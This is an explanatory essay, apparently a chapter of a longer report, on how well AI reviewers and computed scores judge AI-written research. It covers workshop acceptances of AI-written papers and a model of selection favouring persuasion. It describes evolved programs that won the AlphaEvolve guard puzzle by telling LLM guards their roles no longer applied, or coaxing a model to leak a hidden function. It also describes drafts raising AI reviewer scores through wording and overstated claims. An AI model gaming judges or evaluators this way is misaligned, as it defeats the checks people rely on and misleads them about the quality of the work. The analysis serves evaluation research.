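Much of the encouraging evidence about AI reviewers concerns their comments rather than their scores. A review with several mistakes can still be well worth reading, because an author can check each comment and ignore the wrong ones. A score can't be checked this way, so it is useful only if it ranks papers roughly in order of quality. A pipeline that selects papers by score inherits the score's errors.

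Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's comments on ICLR papers overlapped with a human referee's by 39%, compared with 35% between two humans, and 57% of the researchers who tried it called the feedback helpful. Newer models do better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists rated criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence, and found no statistically significant difference between Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro and the top-rated human referee. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews alongside human ones at the 2026 AAAI conference. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but about half agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught.

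The most lopsided result comes from Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard (2026), who run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before journal submission. Inside Higher Ed reported that they expected to find a justification for the service. They had Claude Opus write a matching review for each of 134 human reviews of 124 papers. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors looked at ten pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The editors' verdict matters more, since a language model may favour text written by another one, but ten pairs is a small sample.

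A second experiment from the same year makes the AI judge's verdict look less reliable. For *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) took 44 economics meta-analyses and asked each paper's authors to rank three AI-written reports by how useful they would be for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from tools in which several AI agents debate. The papers' authors preferred the single-pass report, but Gemini ranked one of the debate tools first. Gemini was the only judge whose model family had written none of the reports, so a preference for its own prose can't easily explain the disagreement.

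Havranek and Irsova also compared the AI reports with the journals' referee reports. Three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's report last, while authors who remembered their journal report usually ranked it first and never last. Those authors weren't judging blind, and a report that had already improved their paper had an obvious advantage. Still, the AI judges ranked human reviews at the bottom in both experiments, whether or not people agreed. A pipeline developer who uses an AI judge to choose between two AI reviewers could easily pick the worse one.

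An AI reviewer can criticize a paper well and still reach the wrong verdict. In the test by Shin and colleagues, Llama-405B and o1 matched the experts' lists of strengths and weaknesses about equally well, but Llama-405B rejected 24% of the papers and o1 rejected 3%. The human experts had recorded about twice as many weaknesses as strengths in these rejected papers. The models listed similar numbers of each, and roughly the same number regardless of the paper's content. Such a list could still be useful to an author, but its length is almost no help in deciding whether to accept the paper.

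### What AI reviewers weigh too little

Shin and colleagues sorted every review point by subject, such as the experiments or the prior research, and by quality, such as validity, clarity or novelty. They measured how often a model and the experts raised the same kind of point, using an F1 score from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.95 for weaknesses in validity, but for weaknesses in novelty it was 0.12 for DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini and 0.01 for Llama-405B. Agreement on novelty reached 0.66 when the reviews praised a paper, but the models' reviews rarely pointed out that someone had done the work before.

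These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the study compared categories of criticism without checking whether the criticisms were correct. Lack of information may be part of the problem, since a model can look for a missing baseline in the paper itself but needs other papers to judge novelty. The Stanford tool's literature search should help it judge novelty, though Jiang and Ng don't report whether it does.

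Searching may not be enough if the model also undervalues new ideas when it recognizes them. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Diogo Machado (2026) of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Humans were more likely to select proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o showed no such tendency. Machado calls the sample small. Human evaluators can also be biased against novelty, as in an earlier experiment Liu and colleagues cite, where randomly assigned evaluators gave highly novel proposals lower scores.

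AI reviewers' other weaknesses depend on the field. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared four Claude-based reviewers with graduate students on 72 course projects in statistical modelling. The AI reviewers caught coding errors and invalid inference that the students often overlooked, but they were worse at interpreting results and at criticism that needed knowledge of the subject. A pipeline that follows such a reviewer would probably run more careful experiments, but on questions that may not be worth asking. King and Worthington similarly worry that AI reviews nudge papers towards conventional arguments across science as a whole.

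### Papers nobody had tuned to the reviewer

The people who wrote the ICLR papers behind these error rates and correlations were not writing for the AI reviewer under test. A pipeline wrote The AI Scientist's own papers, but in the reported runs it did not revise them in response to the Automated Reviewer's scores. Jiang and Ng fitted their score to ICLR 2025 reviews, so the 147 test papers were written before the finished tool was available. They now encourage authors to submit a draft, revise it using the feedback and resubmit it, and they suggest that tools like theirs could supply an automated metric for autonomous research systems. Both uses change the papers that the reviewer sees. The 0.42 correlation and the 0.45 false positive rate describe papers from before that change, and measuring them again would require blind expert reviews of drafts already revised using the reviewer's feedback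 or scores.

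## What do acceptances of AI-written papers show?

Developers sometimes submit their pipelines' papers to conferences, so human referees have done blind reviews of a few. In the best-documented case, The AI Scientist's developers submitted three papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop for papers on the limits of deep learning, including methods that failed. They submitted these papers nowhere else and had permission from the ICLR leadership, the workshop's organizers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia.

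### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

The developers gave the pipeline the workshop's theme, and it produced the ideas, code, figures and all the text. Nobody edited the results. The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Referees knew that some were AI-written but not which ones. According to the 2025 preprint by Yamada and colleagues, referees could also decline to review AI-written papers, which may have left a group slightly more sympathetic to such papers.

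One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, and the other two scored below the usual acceptance threshold. The developers had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that succeeded, because researchers had not yet settled whether fully AI-written work belongs in the scientific record. The organizers therefore skipped the meta-review, which turns scores into a decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organizers could in theory still have rejected the paper. According to Yamada and colleagues, the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. So "acceptance" here means scores above that threshold, without a formal decision.

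The successful paper tested a training penalty that discourages a neural network from representing neighbouring items in a sequence very differently. The penalty was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, but on artificial arithmetic problems it didn't help and sometimes made performance worse. The referees liked the clear negative result, but they wanted tests on other networks and tasks and a better explanation of why the penalty should work.

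The developers also reviewed all three papers as if for the main ICLR conference, which accepted 32% of its submissions that year, and judged none of them good enough. They rated the successful paper a borderline accept for the workshop.

### What people discarded before submitting

The three papers came from a much larger pool. The supplement to the *Nature* paper counts the candidates at each stage:

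| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Label noise calibration | 25, shared with the previous paper | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | 1 of 3 |

The team therefore set aside 158 ideas, 27 experimental attempts and 34 write-ups. These counts are higher than those in the 2025 preprint, which mentions only about forty ideas.

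People did this filtering in three steps. First they kept ideas that fit the workshop's call for papers and looked achievable with current models. Then they dropped experiments that crashed or didn't test the stated hypothesis. Finally they checked the drafts for missing citations, broken figures, unclear legends, duplicated plots and excess length.

Experts picked the papers they thought were best, as well as removing obvious failures. According to the preprint, the team chose among manuscripts for their "overall coherence and scientific quality", and Sakana AI's announcement says the team submitted what it thought were the top three, taking diversity into account.

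The developers reply that the pipeline would have written the same three papers without any filtering, along with many worse ones and at a higher total cost. This is a fair defence of the claim that the pipeline can write such a paper, but it doesn't show how often it does. Even if only 10% of its write-ups could pass review, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 37 could, assuming they were independent, and a team with good judgement would have a decent chance of finding it. The real chance would be lower because 24 of the write-ups share one idea. According to the preprint, the aim was to get at least one paper through review, and the success rate was a question for later work.

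### The arithmetic of one in three

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. Three ordinary submissions would therefore yield 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 acceptances on average, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

or about 97%. Getting one paper through is a low bar for a set of three. Even a pipeline whose papers passed only a quarter of the time would manage it in 58% of such attempts.

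We'd expect two acceptances from three ordinary submissions, and these papers got one, but three papers are too few to show whether they were worse than usual or about as good. Three ordinary submissions would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%. That rate reflects both the pipeline and the people who selected the papers, since the three weren't a random sample of what the pipeline writes.

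The paper that passed review ranked in the top 45% of submissions, which Sakana AI has since described as outscoring 55% of the human-written papers. Its score was slightly above the middle of the workshop's pool, based on the opinions of three referees.

### Carl and Zochi

Carl is a research agent from Autoscience Institute, a California startup. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, reported that ICLR 2025 workshops accepted three of Carl's four submissions. Undark (2026) gives the same count and adds that the reviews were double-blind and the amount of human input varied between papers. Autoscience contrasts this result with Sakana AI's one acceptance from three submissions, but four ordinary submissions to a workshop that accepts 70% of papers would get three or more acceptances about 65% of the time.

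Sakana AI and Autoscience disagree about how hard Carl's test was. Yamada and colleagues say that Carl's papers went to a "Tiny Papers" track with much lower standards than a typical workshop, and that the referees on average recommended rejecting each one. They also say that people wrote the related-work sections and edited other parts. Autoscience replies that Carl's papers passed meta-review, and that it submitted to standard workshops while Sakana AI chose a niche workshop on negative results. On these accounts, Sakana AI's paper scored well enough for acceptance but received no final decision, while Carl's papers received favourable decisions despite poor scores. The companies are competitors, so both have an interest in the comparison, and both claimed a first.

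Carl later had a full-length paper accepted at an ICLR 2025 workshop, and Autoscience says people edited only its citations and formatting. It is unclear how many papers Carl wrote to get these acceptances. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read. In a later interview with Buntz (2026), *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, he described running 100 systems on the same goal and taking the best results. If the company also worked that way in 2025, the success rate of three out of four would be for a heavily selected group of papers.

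Zochi, from the company Intology, passed a more selective review when ACL 2025, a leading venue for research on language processing, accepted its paper on getting language models to break their safety rules to the main conference. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%, and another 1,392 for Findings, a companion volume. Intology says in *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* (2025) that the paper's meta-review score of 4 put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

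Zochi's acceptance at ACL, which accepts about 20% of submissions, is harder to explain by luck than an acceptance at a venue that takes 70%, but people did more of the work. Intology says people supplied only a general topic, and Zochi then chose the research direction, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Intology's staff made the figures, fixed errors, checked all the results and code over several rounds of review, and wrote the replies to the referees. Human referees had also seen the work before, because ICLR workshops had accepted an earlier version, which by Intology's account Zochi then improved and tested more thoroughly. Intology describes Zochi as passing peer review "independently", which is hard to reconcile with its staff checking the results and replying to the referees.

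Intology submitted a single paper because it considered that contribution valuable enough. Its one success out of one submission, like The AI Scientist's one out of three, leaves out the papers that people decided not to submit. Luck plays a part at main conferences as well. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, the second committee accepted about 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. At that rate, a developer who submitted six papers that one committee would reject could expect another committee to accept one. Companies also have more reason to announce acceptances than rejections, so the public record probably overstates how often AI-written papers succeed, although Sakana AI did report its two failures and Autoscience its one.

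### Conferences and claims since then

In 2025, Agents4Science became the first venue dedicated to AI-generated research, with AI systems as both authors and reviewers. According to its *Paper Submissions* listing, three AI reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6, and an AI agent audited the code. The listing also has a column for human review. Acceptance depended partly on AI reviewers, so the venue's acceptance rate is not comparable with that of an ICLR workshop.

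The conference recorded human involvement more carefully than the companies did. It graded every paper on four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing the experiments, analysing the data and writing. Each stage got a letter from A, for more than 95% human involvement, to D, for more than 95% AI involvement. A scale like this would show readers that The AI Scientist and Zochi differed in how much people contributed to the writing. It wouldn't show how papers were selected before submission. Even if a paper got a D at every stage, people could have picked it as the best of fifty.

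*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that helped researchers extend a method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual technique for working out how to adjust them. ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted the resulting paper as a main-conference talk. The developers had thoroughly checked the work and edited the manuscript, and they claim only that it was a paper by human researchers who used the system as a tool. The acceptance is evidence that such a tool can contribute to publishable work, but not that a pipeline can produce it alone.

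*ScientistTwo* (2026) makes a much stronger claim without any acceptances from human reviewers. Its developers report that their system's papers score higher on average than papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. The scores come from two AI reviewers, one of them the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose agreement with referees was measured on human-written papers. The developers also scored AI-written papers accepted at Agents4Science, a venue with AI reviewers, and concluded that earlier systems could not meet the standards of top conferences. Acceptance there therefore did not persuade them that the papers were of conference quality, although their own evidence also comes from AI reviewers.

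The table compares the claims that rest on human referees.

| System | Venue and result | Venue's acceptance rate | What people did | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | ICLR 2025 workshop, 1 of 3 above the threshold | 70% | Chose among ideas, experiments and write-ups, with no editing | Its developers, in *Nature*, and elsewhere |
| Carl | ICLR 2025 workshops, 3 of 4 | Roughly 60–70% for ICLR workshops generally | Wrote related-work sections and edited text, by Sakana AI's account | Autoscience, the press and Sakana AI |
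| Zochi | ACL 2025 main conference, 1 of 1 | About 20% | Made figures, checked results, fixed errors and answered referees | Intology |
| The Agentic Scientist | ALIFE 2026 main conference, 1 of 1 | Unclear | Directed the project, checked the work and edited the paper | Its developers |

### What human referees can and can't check

A human acceptance is better evidence than a high score from an AI reviewer because it is partly independent of the pipeline. In The AI Scientist, GPT-4o helped choose which experiments to pursue, and another language model grading the paper may share some of GPT-4o's preferences. The workshop's referees had no part in producing the papers, and the pipeline never received their comments or scores. A paper that scored well only by exploiting one AI reviewer's quirks would probably do worse with human referees.

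The referees were not completely independent either. The people who filtered the papers were machine learning researchers with much the same idea of a good paper as the referees, and their internal review picked the same paper as the strongest. The pipeline's writing instructions also included guidance for this workshop and its interest in negative results. Since developers test AI reviewers against human decisions, AI and human reviewers probably reward some of the same surface features.

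Human referees also usually judge only the manuscript. When the developers examined the code behind the successful workshop paper, they found that the pipeline had drawn its training and test problems from the same random generator without checking for duplicates. About 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. The network could have memorized the answers to those problems, which makes the test set a poor test of whether the penalty helped, especially in a paper about whether networks can handle new combinations. The referees' published comments don't mention the overlap, and the referees would have had little chance of spotting it without the code.

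The manuscript also misled at least one referee about the method. The code applied the penalty to the representations of the inputs, but the developers found that the manuscript's description could make readers think it applied to the network's hidden states, its running memory of the sequence. The referee who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake when summarizing the method, while reporting fairly high confidence. A referee who gave it a 6 chose a confidence level that the form defines as meaning they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

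Negative results are harder to judge, because a method can fail through a bug or a bad idea, and the two can look identical in the paper. Sakana AI defends its choice of workshop by arguing that science needs more places to publish failures. That is a good argument for the workshop, but it doesn't help a referee tell whether a bug or a bad idea caused the failure a pipeline reports. Yamada and colleagues advise against taking the scientific content of their system's papers at face value, and suggest treating the papers as hints of ideas that people could follow up.

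## How does a learned judge differ from a program that computes a score?

The workshop's referees missed the overlap between training and test problems in The AI Scientist's paper, but a few lines of code could have found it. Counting the test problems that also appear in the training set requires no judgment about the paper. Some automated research systems use only programs like this as fitness functions to guide their search, and no model reviews the result.

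### Searching with a computed score

AlphaEvolve is probably the best-known system of this kind. Google DeepMind announced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The user supplies a problem description, a crude starting program and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that returns a number. In each round, a language model receives some of the better programs so far and writes modified versions. The evaluator runs and scores these, and the next round builds on the higher-scoring ones.

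One problem of this type is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The evaluator counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden shape. In the team's standard mode, each program searches for arrangements within a time limit of, say, 100 seconds and receives the score of the best one it finds. One slow model call can therefore start a fast search through millions of arrangements. The score depends only on the arrangement, not on any argument that it is good. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of the 67 problems, beat it on several and fell short on others.

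Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, applied a similar idea to machine learning in a much smaller system called auto-research. A coding agent gets a training script of about 630 lines and a file of plain-English instructions. According to Data Science Dojo, the agent edits the script, trains a small language model for five minutes and reads the score. It saves the change if the score improved and otherwise reverts it. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text outside its training data, so lower is better. According to Garry's List, this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so it allows a fair comparison of different designs. The agent can try about a hundred changes overnight.

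*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that auto-research covers only the coding and the experiments. Suppose the agent also wrote a paper about each change, and an AI reviewer decided which papers to keep. The loop would still propose, score and select, but the agent's explanation of why a change should help would count towards the score. In Karpathy's version the explanation doesn't affect the score, so a change that makes the model worse is discarded however good the reasoning behind it.

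### Comparing the two kinds of score

| | Programmatic fitness function | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The candidate's behaviour when it runs | A description of the work, and in artifact-aware review also the code, logs and data |
| Can a false claim raise the score? | No, because claims are not an input | Yes, if the reviewer accepts the claim |
| Noise between runs | None for a fixed calculation, some when training involves chance | Some, because the model's output is partly random |
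| Sensitivity to wording | None | Often considerable |
| Questions it covers | Those that someone can turn into a computation | Almost any question that a paper can address |
| Cost of one score | From almost nothing to hours of computing | Usually cents to a few dollars |
| Repairing a flaw | Correct the code and rescore the old candidates | Change the instructions or the model, with effects on other scores that are hard to predict |

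A computed score depends only on what the program runs, so it can be exact and still be a proxy for what the researcher wants. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to solve a tiling puzzle for grids of every size, but their evaluator tested only sizes that are perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal on those sizes and inconsistent on the others. Karpathy's score is also a proxy, since a change that helps after five minutes of training may not help after five weeks.

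Both kinds of score are exposed to luck. Two runs of the same training script can end with slightly different scores because training involves random choices. Suppose an agent tries 100 edits that do nothing and keeps every run that beats the best score so far. The chance that the kth run in a sequence is the best yet is 1/k, so if the unedited script counts as the first run, the expected number of edits kept is

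1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The agent would keep about four useless edits, and the recorded score would improve each time. Similarly, an AI reviewer scoring 100 equally good rewrites of a paper would wrongly rate about four as improvements.

Repeating the measurement helps more with the program than with the learned judge. The average of many training runs approaches the script's true average score, whereas repeated reviews keep the reviewer's consistent mistakes. Even with repeated runs, an agent that chooses hundreds of edits by their scores on the same held-out text will gradually fit that text. *CVEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that searches for ways to process scientific data, warns of this effect and the need for a further test on data the search hasn't used. The nearest equivalent for an AI reviewer is a blind rating by human experts, which costs much more than a second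 data file.

Reviews are often cheaper than experiments, since an AlphaEvolve evaluator can run for hours on specialized chips. You and colleagues suggest dividing the cost of a check, c, by how decisive its evidence is, κ, a number between 0 and 1:

effective cost = c / κ

In a made-up example, a $10 experiment with κ = 0.8 has an effective cost of $12.50, while a 50-cent review with κ = 0.02 has an effective cost of $25. A mathematical proof can take experts months to check, but κ is close to 1 once they finish. A simulation may cost very little to run and still have a high effective cost if it leaves out the mechanism that matters, so a program's answer isn't always decisive.

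Writing the program can also take a long time. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would steer the system towards valid solutions. One likely reason is that problems from the mathematical literature often come with a quantity to maximize, while people starting a new project have to work out what to measure. Even a correct score can guide the search poorly. For a puzzle about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of the touching pairs, because it could show when an arrangement was nearly right.

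An AI reviewer can score work on a new question as soon as someone writes a prompt, but if its model is similar to the writer's, it may share the writer's blind spots. Suppose the writer makes a subtle statistical mistake in 10% of its drafts. If the judge misses 20% of such mistakes, independently of what the writer gets wrong, the mistake gets through in 2% of drafts. If the judge has learned the same faulty rule, that figure could approach 10%. Ding and colleagues cite a finding reported with ChemCrow, a language-model agent with chemistry tools, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. A program that measures test accuracy doesn't share the writer's training, but it can still inherit a blind spot if the writer chose the measure, as in The AI Scientist, where a model defines the metrics for its own experiments.

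### What a program computes and what a judge believes

Automated search also exploits programs that compute scores. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited evaluators that checked a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at selected points. A function could pass by being positive at those points even if it was negative between them.

A developer who finds a check missing from a scoring program's code can add it and rescore every saved candidate. The trick that exploited the gap will then fail every time, and the scores of candidates that were already valid won't change.

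Two AlphaEvolve experiments also required the candidate programs to talk to language models. One was a logic puzzle with three doors, hiding $0, $100 and $110, and three guards played by cheap language models. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only about the prize behind Door A. Each candidate program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

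AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. In practice it averaged $83, because the strategy's convoluted questions confused the cheap models. Clearer versions of the same question raised the average to $94. Later candidates abandoned the puzzle's logic and sent messages claiming that the guards' roles no longer applied, which raised the average to the full $110.

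The scoring code added up the winnings correctly. The later candidates got their extra money by changing what the guards accepted as true about their own situation. A program has no such beliefs to change, so a candidate can exploit it only through a gap in what it computes. An AI reviewer has gaps of that kind too (the standard Automated Reviewer never receives a paper's figures, for example), but a candidate can also exploit what the reviewer accepts as true about the work. A manuscript can do this without hidden instructions, for example by overstating what an experiment showed. Researchers have measured how far rewording alone can raise an AI reviewer's score.

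The other experiment shows why judges are harder to repair. Candidate programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a model that knew it but had been told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve eventually found phrasings that led the model to mention the function in its reply, and the best candidates got it to do so faster. The team then limited the model's answers to "yes" or "no". This worked better, but the cheap model often answered incorrectly, especially when the functions were complicated.

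Restricting the replies was possible because the game needed only one word at a time. A reviewer has to read and judge a whole paper, so a developer can't block persuasive text without blocking the paper. Changing the reviewer's instructions can also change scores that were already sound. For example, telling o4-mini to reject when uncertain made it reject more good papers.

The cost of model calls makes this weakness worse. Testing one program took 72 calls in the guard puzzle and hundreds in the function game, so the team used very cheap models. Developers of a pipeline that scores thousands of drafts have a similar reason to choose a weaker judge, and a long search has more chances to find that judge's weak points.

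### Mathematics and machine-checked proofs

A program comes closest to replacing the judge in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and software checks every step. The score is effectively 1 or 0, and a confident tone can't raise it. For such problems, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) roughly equates knowing something with constructing an object that a verifier accepts.

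Georgiev and colleagues linked this kind of check to AlphaEvolve's search. One of their problems was to make Kakeya sets in a finite space as small as possible. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve's evaluator could count the points in a set for any given prime, but it could not prove that a construction works for infinitely many primes. In three dimensions, Google's Deep Think wrote a proof of a formula for the size of a new construction. The team compared the formula with computed sizes for several primes, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

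The chain of automated checks failed in the four-dimensional case of the same problem. The proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, and no exact formula existed to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model received roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, which a program can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, a person or a model had to judge which proofs looked sound enough to publish.

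The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Formal checking in Lean should catch this kind of sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unformalized proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

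The most basic question a Lean proof leaves open is whether the formal theorem and proof match the ones in the paper. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, came with a Lean proof in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but Lean has not checked the written proof that mathematicians are reading.

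Lean can't show that a theorem matters either. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant, and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A checked proof also doesn't show how the model found it. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them with the model. He would also like OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

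### Combining a program with a judge

Many research pipelines already use both learned judges and computed scores. The AI Scientist runs its experiments, which exposes code that crashes, and then GPT-4o compares the experiments that work. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses a model earlier, to check a proposed idea for missing details, logical flaws and doubtful ratings of novelty or impact, and to write search queries that fill the gaps. A program search in the style of AlphaEvolve then tests the resulting code. The model's feedback can influence which algorithms the system tries, but a weak algorithm still scores poorly when it runs.

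*EPOCH* (2026) makes the division more formal with an "evidence contract", which specifies the support a claim needs before the system may keep a candidate as a discovery. Rejected candidates remain available for later searches. The contract standardizes how the outputs of validation programs count as evidence, but not the programs themselves, because those that validate results in one domain can't replace those in another.

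If a pipeline adds the judge's score to the program's, a persuasive draft can make up for a failed check. Requiring drafts to pass the check first prevents this, but the judge still chooses among all the drafts that pass. The more drafts pass, the more the final choice depends on the judge's errors.

The model by You and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a pipeline needs the hard check. For a correlation of at least ρ between score and true value, the share of claims checked, q, must satisfy

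q ≥ 1 − √((1/ρ² − 1) / r)

where r is again the variance of the judge's error divided by the variance of true value. With r = 1 and a target of 0.95, the pipeline must check about 67% of claims. If each paper gets either a complete check or none, the requirement rises to about 89%. An occasional spot check therefore adds little to the correlation when the judge is this noisy. Both figures assume that the judge's errors average zero, so a pipeline that selects papers by score would probably need more checks.

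### Parts of research that no program can score

In assessing AI-written papers, Zhang and colleagues distinguish what a program can check from what needs an AI reviewer. A program can check whether a number in a paper matches the results file and whether a reference points to a real publication. They regard novelty as inherently subjective and leave it to AI reviewers. Some questions fall in between, because a program can only partly answer them. It can confirm that a cited paper exists, but not easily that the paper supports the sentence citing it.

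Experimental design is even harder to score with a program. A program can compute that a new method beat a baseline by two points, but someone has to decide whether the baseline was a fair comparison and whether the test is relevant to the paper's hypothesis. Interpreting results is hard for the same reason, especially when an experiment fails. A program can rule out some bugs, and more experiments can narrow the possible explanations, but no general computation can identify the right one from the results.

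How much a program can check also varies by field. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* lists complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as areas that often lack cheap, clear and low-noise evaluators. For Project APE's economics papers, a program can rerun the statistical analysis and confirm every coefficient, but not the assumptions behind the estimates.

Importance may be the hardest quality to compute. Citation counts are the most obvious measure, but they take years to accumulate and reflect fashion as well as merit. New drafts have no citations, so a pipeline choosing among them needs a human or AI judge to decide which result is most important.

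## Why does picking the highest-scoring paper favour persuasion over correctness?

In the earlier example of ten equally good drafts, the judge's errors alone determined which draft won. Real drafts also differ in quality, and a simple model shows how much those differences affect which one is selected.

### Quality plus persuasiveness

Give each draft a true quality Q and a persuasiveness P, and let the judge's score be their sum:

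S = Q + P

Q is how correct and useful the research is. P is everything else that affects the score, including fluent prose and the judge's random errors. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) across drafts, with a mean of zero, so a draft with Q = 0 is of average quality for its batch.

To find the winner's expected quality, split Q into a part that moves with the score and a remainder:

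Q = bS + remainder, with b = cov(Q, S) / var(S)

Here cov is covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, and var is variance, the square of the standard deviation. This choice of b leaves the remainder uncorrelated with S. If Q and P are jointly normal, the remainder is also independent of S, so picking a draft for its high score leaves the remainder's average at zero. The winner's expected quality is therefore b times its expected score.

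Suppose a judge scores 100 drafts as S = Q + P, where quality Q and persuasiveness P are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Since var(S) is 2, the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Since cov(Q, S) is 1, the slope b = cov(Q, S)/var(S) is one half, so the winner's expected quality and persuasiveness are each about 1.77. A judge that could see Q directly would pick a draft with an expected quality of 2.51.

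| Standard deviation of P (Q has 1) | Correlation of Q and P | Winner's score | Winner's Q | Winner's P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 4.04 | −0.31 | 4.35 |

If persuasiveness varies twice as much as quality, the winner is still better on average than a random draft, but four fifths of its score is persuasiveness. If quality and persuasiveness also have a correlation of −0.6, b turns negative and the winner is worse on average than a random draft. Larger batches then lower the winner's quality further, from about −0.19 with 10 drafts to −0.40 with 1,000.

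Selection lowers quality when cov(Q, S) is negative, which happens when

ρ < −σ_Q / σ_P

where ρ is the correlation between Q and P, and σ_Q and σ_P are their standard deviations. A correlation can't go below −1, so in this model selection can only do harm if persuasiveness varies more than quality. At twice the spread, the correlation has to be below −0.5.

The model assumes that quality is a single number, that the judge adds Q and P with constant weights, that both are normal and that the drafts are independent. Pipelines often violate the last assumption. One idea in The AI Scientist's workshop submission led to 24 write-ups from 8 experiments, and manuscripts that describe the same experiment have nearly the same Q. If quality varies only a fifth as much as persuasiveness, the best of 100 drafts gains 0.10 in quality and 2.46 in persuasiveness (in units of P's standard deviation). In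 that case, a correlation between Q and P just below −0.2 makes selection harmful.

### Why polish might cost quality

A negative correlation could come from a limited budget. You and colleagues model an author who splits one unit of effort between finding the truth, e, and improving how the work looks, 1 − e. The author's payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

where f is the return on truth-seeking, q is again how often referees verify, and γ is the return on polish when they don't. The author keeps adding research effort until its marginal return, f′(e), falls to (1 − q)γ. As an example, take f(e) = 2e − e² and referees who verify a quarter of papers. With γ = 1, the author spends about 63% of the effort on research. If a writing tool raises γ to 2, the share drops to 25%, and at γ = 3 it is zero.

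A pipeline with a fixed number of model calls per draft has the same trade-off, because calls used for rewriting can't be used to rerun experiments. Honest reporting can also lower a draft's score. A draft that reports that its gain vanished with a second random seed is more accurate than one based on a single seed, but less impressive.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

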